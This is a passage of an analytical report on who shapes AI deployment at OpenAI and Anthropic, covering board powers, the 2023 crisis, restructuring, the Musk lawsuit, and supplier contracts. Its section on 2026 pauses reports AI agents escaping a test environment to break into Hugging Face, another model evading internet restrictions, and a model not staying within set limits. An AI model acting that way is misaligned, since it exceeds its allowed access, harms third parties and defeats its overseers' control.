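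How much Karnofsky changed OpenAI's decisions is hard to establish. Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, but a director works mostly by persuasion, and nobody can check what would have happened without him. He also had personal ties to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI might have listened to him without the grant, but he probably wouldn't have had a vote.

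The seat was also temporary. Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant had bought it for a few years. By November 2023 he was no longer a director, and neither of OpenAI's two big early donors took part in the board's decision that month.

### Five days in November 2023

By then OpenAI consisted of a nonprofit and several companies controlled by the nonprofit's board. Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits and owned a minority stake in one of these companies. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote in choosing its members.

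Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or a warning. Three directors had left earlier, leaving six, so four votes were enough. The votes came from Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur. If the three departed directors' seats had been filled, the four would have needed a fifth vote.

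On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive in a video call. He got five to ten minutes' notice, and Microsoft got little more. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, who had chaired the board, resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

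The investors started to organise over the weekend. The Information reported that the investment firms Tiger Global and Sequoia were trying to get Altman reinstated, and Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft and Thrive Capital, another investor, wanted the same. Investors also drew up a list of possible new directors. On Saturday the board agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but it missed the deadline for doing so.

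On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati and other senior managers pushed for a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. They also approached Anthropic about a deal that could have led to a merger, but Dario Amodei refused. Dozens of employees announced they were leaving.

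On Monday, Microsoft said that Altman, Brockman and several colleagues would join it to run a new AI research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly apologised for his part in Altman's dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached an agreement, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who had reportedly been on the investors' list. Microsoft had tried to get a seat but did not receive one. Altman and Brockman did not return to the board at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. In March 2024 the investigation concluded that his behaviour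 "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

The directors kept their legal powers throughout those five days. Nobody outvoted them, and no court overturned their decision. They could have kept Shear as chief executive and stayed on the board, but the company would have had only about 25 employees left.

The dispute was only partly about how OpenAI released its systems. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, directors with the power to stop any release were not properly informed about the most important one. That would explain why they acted against the chief executive rather than a particular product, since they could not use that power well without information they trusted.

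### Did the investors win, or the staff?

The investors wanted Altman back, but the timing of his return suggests that the staff made the difference. By Sunday night the investors had lobbied the directors, suggested replacements and mediated in person, and the board had still appointed somebody else. On Monday almost the entire staff signed a letter threatening to leave, and a day later the board agreed to bring him back. The staff's effect is hard to isolate, though, because Microsoft's job offer came on the same day as the letter, and managers who supported Altman had been pressing the board since the weekend.

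Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to leave believable. Employees who need a salary will sign a letter more readily, and the board will take their signatures more seriously, if a rich company has already hired their boss and has the computers to carry on the work. But Microsoft was acting as an employer, and any company with enough money and computing power could have made the same offer without owning shares in OpenAI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did make its offer more convincing.

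Investors had a second source of pressure, mainly through the staff. Thrive was leading a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and The Information reported that the dismissal put the sale at risk. Suppose an employee held shares worth $1 million at that price. If the sale went ahead, she could sell some of them for cash. If the crisis halved OpenAI's value and Thrive withdrew, she would have $500,000 in shares that she could not easily sell. Even if she believed that the board's move made a serious AI accident a little less likely, she would bear this loss herself for a benefit shared by everyone in the world.

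Investors face the same financial calculation as employees who own shares, but with more money at stake. These employees may therefore push in the same direction as investors without being asked. This makes staff a poor check on commercial pressure when caution would cost a lot of money, and it means that an investor with no vote can have many allies inside the company.

Money was surely not the only reason why people signed. The board had explained very little, and many employees were loyal to Altman or thought the directors had acted recklessly. Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. People who don't sign an open letter are also easy to identify when nearly everyone else has. We cannot tell from the letter how many of the 745 would have signed if they had owned no shares, so we cannot properly separate the influence of money from that of the other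 reasons.

### The structure since October 2025

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes how the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed the company to keep the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead in return for a list of commitments. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation.

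The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares called Class N. (Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they carry no votes.) Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the holder of OpenAI's Class N shares has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It also has the power to remove them, but that power is not described as "sole", so other shareholders might be able to remove a director too. Even if they could, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

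| Who | Main powers under the undertakings | Degree of say |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation's board | Appoints and can remove OpenAI Group's directors; must approve a sale of the company or a change to its mission | Direction, through its choice of directors |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds | Veto |
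| The committee's chair | Attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as an observer and receives the directors' papers | Information |
| California's attorney general | Gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission; meets OpenAI's leaders regularly | Information, and a right to go to court over the agreement |
| Delaware's attorney general | Gets advance notice of significant changes in governance | Information |

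The committee comes closer than any other body at a leading developer to giving people who do not answer to investors a formal veto over releases. It could already stop a release before the restructuring, but OpenAI's published safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, still describe it as overseeing management's decisions and do not mention this power.

OpenAI Group's directors must also follow a stricter rule than the balancing duty of an ordinary public benefit corporation. On questions of safety and security, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits all of humanity. For example, if delaying a model by three months would cost $5 billion in revenue but make serious misuse less likely, the directors could not weigh the shareholders' loss against the reduced risk, although other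 boards could.

A director who wants to release the model can get around this by arguing that the revenue pays for research the mission depends on. The board can also get around it by deciding that the question is not about safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets "safety and security", and that the contract giving the committee its right of approval is unpublished. The coalition wants to know, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. A decision about which customers may use a model, and for what purposes, could easily fall outside the committee's remit.

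Published figures for who owns OpenAI Group differ, partly because they come from different dates. Microsoft received 27% in the restructuring, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). In September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's total value at $852 billion in May. On those two figures, the Foundation would own a little over 23%. Issuing new shares also shrinks existing shareholders' percentages, so if new investors bought 10% of the enlarged company, a 27% stake would fall to 24.3%. Percentages also depend on whether they include rights to acquire shares later.

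The size of each owner's stake has little effect on who controls OpenAI Group. Microsoft may well own more of the company than the Foundation does, but it appoints none of the directors. The Foundation could sell most of its ordinary stake and still appoint all of them, as long as it kept its Class N shares.

The more serious doubt is whether the Foundation is independent of the company it controls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The two boards have mostly the same members, including Altman. Before September 2026, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only person who sat on the Foundation's board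 but not the company's.

OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors after the restructuring. Two more people, both heads of companies that are significant OpenAI customers, joined the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group in July 2026, and Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. If nobody has left, the Foundation has 11 directors and needs six votes to replace OpenAI Group's board. Only Kolter and Christiano are not on that board, so at least four of the votes would have to come from people who are.

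Christiano's appointment to the board strengthens the committee, which he also joined. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. OpenAI had also promised that a second director would sit only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, and he meets that condition if he stays off the company's board. He had advised Open Philanthropy in 2017. Unlike Karnofsky's seat, his did not come as part of a $30 million grant, and it gives him a share in a veto that Karnofsky never had.

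### A donor goes to court

Musk, who had failed to get what he wanted from his co-founders, had meanwhile sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, claiming that they had turned a charity he had funded into a moneymaking business. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled. Ruwitch (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, nearly 4,000 times what Musk had donated.

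The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). The jurors found that any harm to Musk had happened before the cut-off dates, which varied by claim from August 2021 to August 2022.

The jury answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose, or whether OpenAI's lawyers were correct that Musk's donations were unconditional. The case shows how little time donors have to assert any rights they may have over what a nonprofit developer becomes, but it does not prove that they have none. OpenAI changed gradually over several years, and a donor who waits to see where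 such changes lead may miss the deadline.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His company xAI also appealed over the summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets, according to International Business Times. Part of Musk's own lawsuit remained open. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator for his antitrust and other claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

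The trial gave outsiders useful testimony about how OpenAI's safety committee works. Kolter told the court that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, but it has gaps. Kolter did not say in the published extracts which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or why the committee asked for them. The committee has had its authority since September 2024, so both cases could date from before the restructuring. Management's lack of resistance may mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management would accept. A case in which executives badly wanted to release a model and the committee refused would be more informative.

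### The pauses of 2026

The structure came under much greater strain in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's account shows that OpenAI's staff had made many decisions before the attack. On 27 June, employees linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The break-in followed within a week, and OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

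A veto over releases does little to control decisions like these about use inside the developer. The committee can also require safeguards during development, but it first has to know there is a problem. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anybody had told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them with oversight. OpenAI did say that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

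In August, OpenAI halted some training and evaluation work when Astra, its next model, approached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and further steps to slow training. It restarted its largest training run ten days later and began to release Astra in early September. OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after another model got around restrictions on internet access. At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set during internal tests.

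It is unclear from the outcomes alone who made these decisions. Executives can pause training or postpone a product on their own authority. The committee can demand safeguards and halt a release, so it could have ordered OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or signaled that it would not approve the model. Investors had no formal way to order or prevent any of this, so they would have had to persuade someone who did. They might have wanted the delays, since another break-in could have ruined OpenAI's planned public share offering, or they might have disliked them.

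OpenAI's employees also had a say, but much less of one than in 2023, when the company could not have replaced 745 people in a week. A few days before the attack on Hugging Face, the company's head of safety systems announced that he was leaving. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, David Robinson, who had overseen safety reports for 12 major launches, later resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's "culture is broken". A resignation like this attracts attention, and perhaps it helped those arguing for a pause, but OpenAI can replace one safety lead.

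Employees are also less likely to walk out en masse in favour of caution than in support of a popular chief executive, because they would be threatening the value of their own shares. OpenAI's rule against weighing shareholders' profits on safety questions does not solve this problem, because it applies only to directors. Executives and staff, many of whom are shareholders, decide whether to stop a suspicious test, how to describe it to their superiors and whether it reaches the committee.

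## Do cloud and chip suppliers gain influence that their shares do not give them?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biggest corporate investors are also their suppliers. Microsoft appoints none of OpenAI's directors, and Amazon and Google cannot vote on general matters at Anthropic, but these three companies provide much of the computing power the two developers use to train and run their models. A developer that would struggle to replace a supplier may do what that supplier wants, even if the supplier has no vote.

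Suppose a cloud company asks a developer not to sell its new model through a rival cloud. Agreeing would cost the developer $200 million in lost sales, while losing access to the cloud company's computers would cost it $3 billion. If only money matters, the developer should agree when it thinks there is more than a one-in-15 chance that refusing would end the relationship. The supplier may not have to ask, because managers who know how much the developer depends on it can drop an idea before anyone formally proposes it. This kind of influence therefore leaves little evidence.

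Cutting off a developer would also lose the supplier money. If the developer's business earns the supplier $1 billion in profit, giving that up just to keep some sales away from a rival would be foolish, and the developer's managers know this. But the supplier has cheaper ways to show displeasure, such as delivering new capacity late, charging more at the next renewal or promoting a competing model. The developer has more reason to fear these measures than a complete cut-off, because the supplier could afford to take them.

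### Microsoft and OpenAI, from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, puts Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion. For several years Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider. It also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud platform, Azure, had the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API, the connection through which other companies' software uses the models.

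One contract clause gave OpenAI power over Microsoft. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) reports that OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). If it did, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had but risked losing access to later ones. Microsoft faced the same risk if the technology reached a set level of profitability. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

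The AGI clause affected deployment more than anything else in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in early 2025, it could have kept the company's most powerful future systems from Microsoft, the company best able to sell them worldwide. The board might have wanted to do this out of concern for safety, but it could also have threatened to do it to get better commercial terms. Microsoft had no say in the declaration.

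OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) said an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". So OpenAI's board lost the power to end Microsoft's access by declaring AGI. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement what the guardrails were or who would judge whether they were appropriate.

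Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, which had let Microsoft match a rival's offer before OpenAI could accept it. In return, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

An amendment on 27 April 2026 made Microsoft's licence, which runs through 2032, non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI still has to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress, so a declaration of AGI would not end them.

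| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment | Bearing on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling OpenAI's API | Only through Azure | Only through Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | Through any cloud, but new products normally go to Azure first | Direct: affects who can get access, and where |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, with access to future models at risk after AGI | Exclusive until AGI; models and products through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 | Direct: lets Microsoft put the models into its own products |
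| Declaring AGI | OpenAI's board alone | A panel must verify it | No effect on revenue payments | Direct at first, now much reduced |
| Open-weight models | Apparently restricted | Allowed if they meet capability criteria | No reported change | Direct: affects whether anyone can download a model |
| AGI work by Microsoft | Not with OpenAI's research | Allowed, with limits on computing power if it uses OpenAI's technology before AGI | No reported change | Affects Microsoft's systems, not OpenAI's |
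| Revenue share paid to Microsoft | Yes | Until the panel verifies AGI | Capped, through 2030 | None directly |
| Buying computing power | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No such right; $250 billion more of Azure | Microsoft remains the main cloud partner | None directly |

Two of the October changes show that Microsoft's contract had limited what OpenAI could do with its models. OpenAI announced that it could "now" give US national security customers access through any cloud. Before that, a defence agency that ran its systems on Amazon's cloud could not simply add OpenAI's API, even if OpenAI was willing to supply it. OpenAI also announced that it could now release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. That wording suggests Microsoft's consent had mattered before, at least for some models.

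Both restrictions made commercial sense for Microsoft. When customers rent OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft sells them the computing power. When they rent the models from Amazon, Microsoft gets at most its share of OpenAI's revenue, and when they download a model for free, it earns nothing unless they run the model on Azure. A clause that forbids open-weight releases works as a veto whatever the reason for it. There is no sign that Microsoft used either restriction to keep a dangerous model from the public, but an investor worried about safety could in principle negotiate the same terms for that purpose.

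### Why Microsoft gave up its exclusivity

OpenAI had found other cloud suppliers before Microsoft agreed to let it sell all its products through them. It made a deal with Oracle and, in the summer of 2025, arranged to use Google's cloud. In February 2026, Amazon became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not sue, and in April it allowed OpenAI to use any cloud.

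By then Microsoft had good reason not to enforce its exclusivity by suing OpenAI. Microsoft had disclosed a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders, and Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion. Microsoft also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion.

Microsoft may also have wanted exclusivity less than before. It had already put Anthropic's Claude models into its office software and offered Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on Azure. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought that both companies were reducing their dependence on each other, and that Microsoft could now offer whichever models were best. His colleague Wes Miller added that the change might distract regulators who worried about Microsoft locking customers in. It is unclear how much each reason mattered, but they all suggest that Microsoft's exclusive position had become harder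 to defend.

Microsoft still has an advantage in timing, because new OpenAI products go to Azure first unless Microsoft can't or won't support what they need. This gives Microsoft priority over other cloud providers but not a veto, since OpenAI can launch elsewhere if Microsoft refuses. Microsoft might be able to delay a launch slightly while it decides.

### The GPT-4 test in India

A cloud company with only a supply contract has to persuade OpenAI to release a model, but a company with a licence to the model may be able to release it itself.

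This may already have happened with GPT-4. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Microsoft deployed a version of the model in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. That body reviewed models and was separate from the board of directors. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and left at the end of 2024, testified about the deployment at Musk's trial against the company in 2026. She did not think this version was very risky, but she objected to the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have safety procedures that it followed reliably as its models became more powerful.

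Published accounts of her testimony differ on who was responsible. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports a decision to launch test versions in India through OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, without initial approval. By that account, OpenAI's managers could have agreed to the test or even proposed it. If they did, OpenAI bypassed its own reviewers with a partner's help. If Microsoft acted alone, an investor with no vote was able to release a model to the public before the developer had finished checking it.

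Campbell was also testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI, whose lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than xAI did. This doesn't contradict what she said about India. The India episode is still the closest known case of an OpenAI investor affecting when a model reached users. Microsoft was able to do so because it had access to the model and a search engine to put it in, not because it held shares.

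A safety board inside a developer can control a partner's release only if the licence makes the board's approval a condition. The OpenAI Foundation has a committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, but whether it can also halt Microsoft's depends on terms that the public announcements leave out.

The October 2025 agreement also covered models that OpenAI does not release. It gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's "research", meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI gave "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as an example of this research. Microsoft might therefore have some right to a model that OpenAI decided was too risky to sell and kept for its own researchers.

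A right to study such a model would not necessarily include a right to sell it, and the announcement did not settle the point. It is also unclear whether the April amendment changed these research rights. The rights took on more practical importance in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A partner's access to a model like that might matter almost as much as a public release.

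### Anthropic's suppliers

In its early years, Anthropic depended on two suppliers, Amazon and Google. They agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to Muppidi and Huang in *Future in motion*. Anthropic has since signed dozens of contracts with other companies, including chipmakers, data centre start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners. Tom Brown, its chief compute officer, also led an effort to use chips from several makers.

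The draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in September listed minimum spending commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the amended version of 2 November raised Google's figure to $121.3 billion and Microsoft's to $44.9 billion. The three commitments together total $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend. The cancellation terms below come from the September draft and from later reports on the public version.

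| Supplier | Commitment | How firm it is | The supplier's other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, through 2033 | Anthropic must pay any shortfall | Investor, distributor, competitor |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, through April 2036 | Anthropic must pay any shortfall; it can leave only if Amazon commits a material breach | Investor, lender, distributor, competitor |
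| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, through 2033 | Anthropic can leave only if Microsoft commits a material breach and does not put it right | Investor, distributor, competitor |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Neither side can cancel unless there is a default | Investor, lender |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Largely cancellable with 90 days' notice, on the draft's terms | Competitor |

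The contracts with Amazon and Google are "take or pay". If Anthropic spent only $90 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would still owe the other $20 billion, provided Amazon had delivered the computing power. Sean points out that the cloud companies are paid only as they deliver capacity, so a supplier that builds too slowly is paid late.

The contracts restrain the suppliers as well as Anthropic. Mint's *Explained* reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, so if it disliked a release, its strongest threat would be to turn off the computers Anthropic uses. That would presumably be a material breach. Anthropic could then cancel the rest of its $110 billion commitment, and Amazon would have to find another customer for Rainier, a data centre campus dedicated to Anthropic's models. Computing power is so scarce that it might find one quickly.

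Amazon's shares also make its threat to turn off the computers less believable. If doing so reduced Anthropic's value by just 5%, Amazon would lose about $8 billion on its $159 billion stake, in addition to the lost cloud business. A supplier with no stake could be more aggressive. Investing can therefore weaken this source of influence, though a large stake may also make the developer more willing to listen.

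SpaceX has no disclosed stake in Anthropic and controls a rival developer. The draft prospectus described SpaceX's contract with Anthropic, then worth up to $84.5 billion, as largely cancellable at 90 days' notice, but CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* does not specify which side can give notice. If SpaceX can, it could respond to an Anthropic decision by withdrawing a large amount of computing power within three months, without breaking the contract. It would lose a very large customer, but Musk has more reason than Amazon to want Anthropic to fall behind.

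Google's position is stronger than its cloud contract alone would make it, because Anthropic could still need Google's chips after switching cloud companies. Anthropic uses these chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and gets some of them through other companies. The Broadcom leases appear to be largely for TPUs. If they are, contracts worth up to $282.5 billion depend on a chip designed by Google, a competitor. Anthropic also expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and others, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

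Chip and cloud suppliers can also affect deployment without trying to. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became popular in 2025, the company did not have enough computing power to meet demand, so it limited free use of its products and raised some prices. The shortage affected who could use Claude and how much. A supplier's late delivery can lead to similar limits.

### Suppliers that also sell Claude

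Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers, bill them, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. For the first three quarters of 2026, the figure was about 44%, according to Clubic. That implies a fall to around 40% in the third quarter, but Anthropic's total revenue rose to about $17 billion that quarter, so the three companies still sold nearly $7 billion worth of Claude.

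Cloud companies have a say over how Claude is sold through their own channels. They can promote it heavily, list it beside a dozen competitors or steer customers to their own models. They also learn what customers pay. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports Anthropic's concern that cloud providers' knowledge of its prices and commercial terms could influence how they allocate computing power. In the terms used earlier, this knowledge is information, and it is more useful to a competitor than to a pension fund.

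Suppose Anthropic wants to restrict a new model to 50 vetted customers because the model is good at hacking. A cloud company that sells Anthropic's models would lose some sales. It could complain, ask for its own customers to be among the 50, or give a competitor's model the best place in its catalogue for a few months. It could not release the model itself unless its contract allowed that. But Anthropic's managers would have to consider the complaint, since the cloud company might bring in a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

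Anthropic acknowledges that its cloud providers' several roles could create conflicts of interest, and warns that its ties to them have attracted attention from competition authorities and could attract more. Google's and Amazon's stakes are capped, but the caps do not reduce Anthropic's need for their computers. Google's cap is 14.99%, and Hindustan Times reports that each company can waive its own cap.

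### What losing a supplier would cost

Anthropic does not publish how much of its computing power comes from each supplier, so the effect of losing one can only be estimated roughly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down Anthropic's computing costs by use for the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers and up to about 7% to free access. The rest, at least 66%, went to training, research and internal use.

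If a supplier that provides 30 of every 100 units of Anthropic's computing power disappeared overnight, Anthropic would have 70 units left. It could keep all its users by continuing to use 34 units to serve them, but this would leave 36 units for research instead of 66, a cut of about 45%. The public might hardly notice, but Anthropic's next model could fall months behind its competitors'.

This assumes that Anthropic can move its work freely between different companies' chips. Anthropic manages its computing power as a single pool, which helps, but in its prospectus it calls moving to other providers "costly, time-consuming". Some customers would probably lose service in the first weeks while engineers adapted software to other chips. Anthropic also has no spare machines, because demand already exceeds what it can serve.

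Anthropic could try to buy replacement capacity at short notice. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that the company spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing power, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. This spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

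The published totals imply that Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter is about $9.9 billion. A supplier that accounts for 30% of the bill would receive about $3 billion a quarter. If replacing that capacity cost 50% more, Anthropic would pay an extra $1.5 billion a quarter. The 50% is a guess, and the real difference could be larger if several developers wanted the same machines.

If Anthropic lost a cloud company, it would also lose a sales channel. A cloud that accounted for half of Anthropic's sales through cloud partners would bring in about $3.4 billion a quarter. If half of those customers switched to buying directly from Anthropic and the rest left, Anthropic would lose $1.7 billion of revenue a quarter. It would save about $540 million in fees, since the clouds keep around 16 cents of each dollar, according to a Reuters estimate for 2025. With the extra cost of computing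 power, Anthropic would be about $2.7 billion worse off per quarter, less whatever it saved by serving fewer customers.

| Effect per quarter in this example | Amount |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of replacement computing power | $1.5 billion |
| Revenue from customers who leave | $1.7 billion |
| Fees saved | –$0.5 billion |
| Total loss, before savings on serving fewer customers | about $2.7 billion |

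Anthropic has enough cash to survive that for a while. Most of the danger is that it may not find replacement capacity. Brown told a Group of 20 event in September 2026 that the world was in a "huge shortage" of the power and labour that AI needs, and Anthropic has reported that the chipmaker TSMC could not always meet demand. If nobody has computers to rent out, cash doesn't help much, and Anthropic's researchers would have to make do with fewer.

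A supplier with a 30% share would therefore have real leverage, mainly over research. It is less certain that the supplier could use this leverage to influence a release, because Anthropic would have to believe that it cared enough about that release to give up about $12 billion a year in payments. Anthropic would be much more likely to agree to a minor request, such as launching on all three clouds on the same day, than to release a model it considered dangerous.

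### Funding that depends on growth

Some suppliers attach targets to their funding. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, with $5 billion becoming available each time Anthropic reaches a set amount of computing capacity. Google can make up to $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out these targets in the contracts it published.

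Tying funding to a revenue target can make delaying a release more expensive, even though the target doesn't cover releases. Google had $20 billion left to provide to Anthropic before the IPO, and spending $10 billion on shares in the private placement reduced this to about $10 billion. Suppose Anthropic needs another $1 billion of revenue by December to receive the rest, and its safety staff want to postpone a model that would bring in that amount. The delay would cost Anthropic $1 billion of revenue and put about $10 billion of funding at risk.

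Missing the target would not make Anthropic $10 billion poorer, because Google's money is an investment for which Anthropic has to give shares or notes in return. After its IPO, Anthropic can also raise money from many other investors. The same target would have been a much stronger reason to release the model in 2023, when the company had few backers and little cash.

Broadcom's terms add another cost. It will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for the quarterly fees on its equipment, in effect lending Anthropic the money to pay them. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic issued all $42 billion at the higher rate, it would owe about $1.7 billion more in interest in the first year. The difference would then grow, because interest is added to the debt every quarter. These terms give Broadcom a say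 over Anthropic's finances, but only an indirect say over its models.

The commitments probably put more pressure on Anthropic than any of these targets do. About $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. If it held back a model for three months, it would lose the sales but still owe its suppliers about $17 billion for that quarter, provided they delivered. Executives who want to postpone a release know this even if nobody from Amazon or Google contacts them.

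A developer that pauses training can reduce the financial loss by using the spare capacity for research or to serve more of the customers who are already waiting. Anthropic paused some training for about a month in 2026 despite its spending commitments, so such commitments don't make restraint impossible. But the bills rise with each new contract, and $447.5 billion of the total is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic could easily afford the pause in 2026, but a similar one may be much harder to afford in a year when revenue has stopped growing and the computers keep arriving.

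## Can public shareholders change how Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX use AI?

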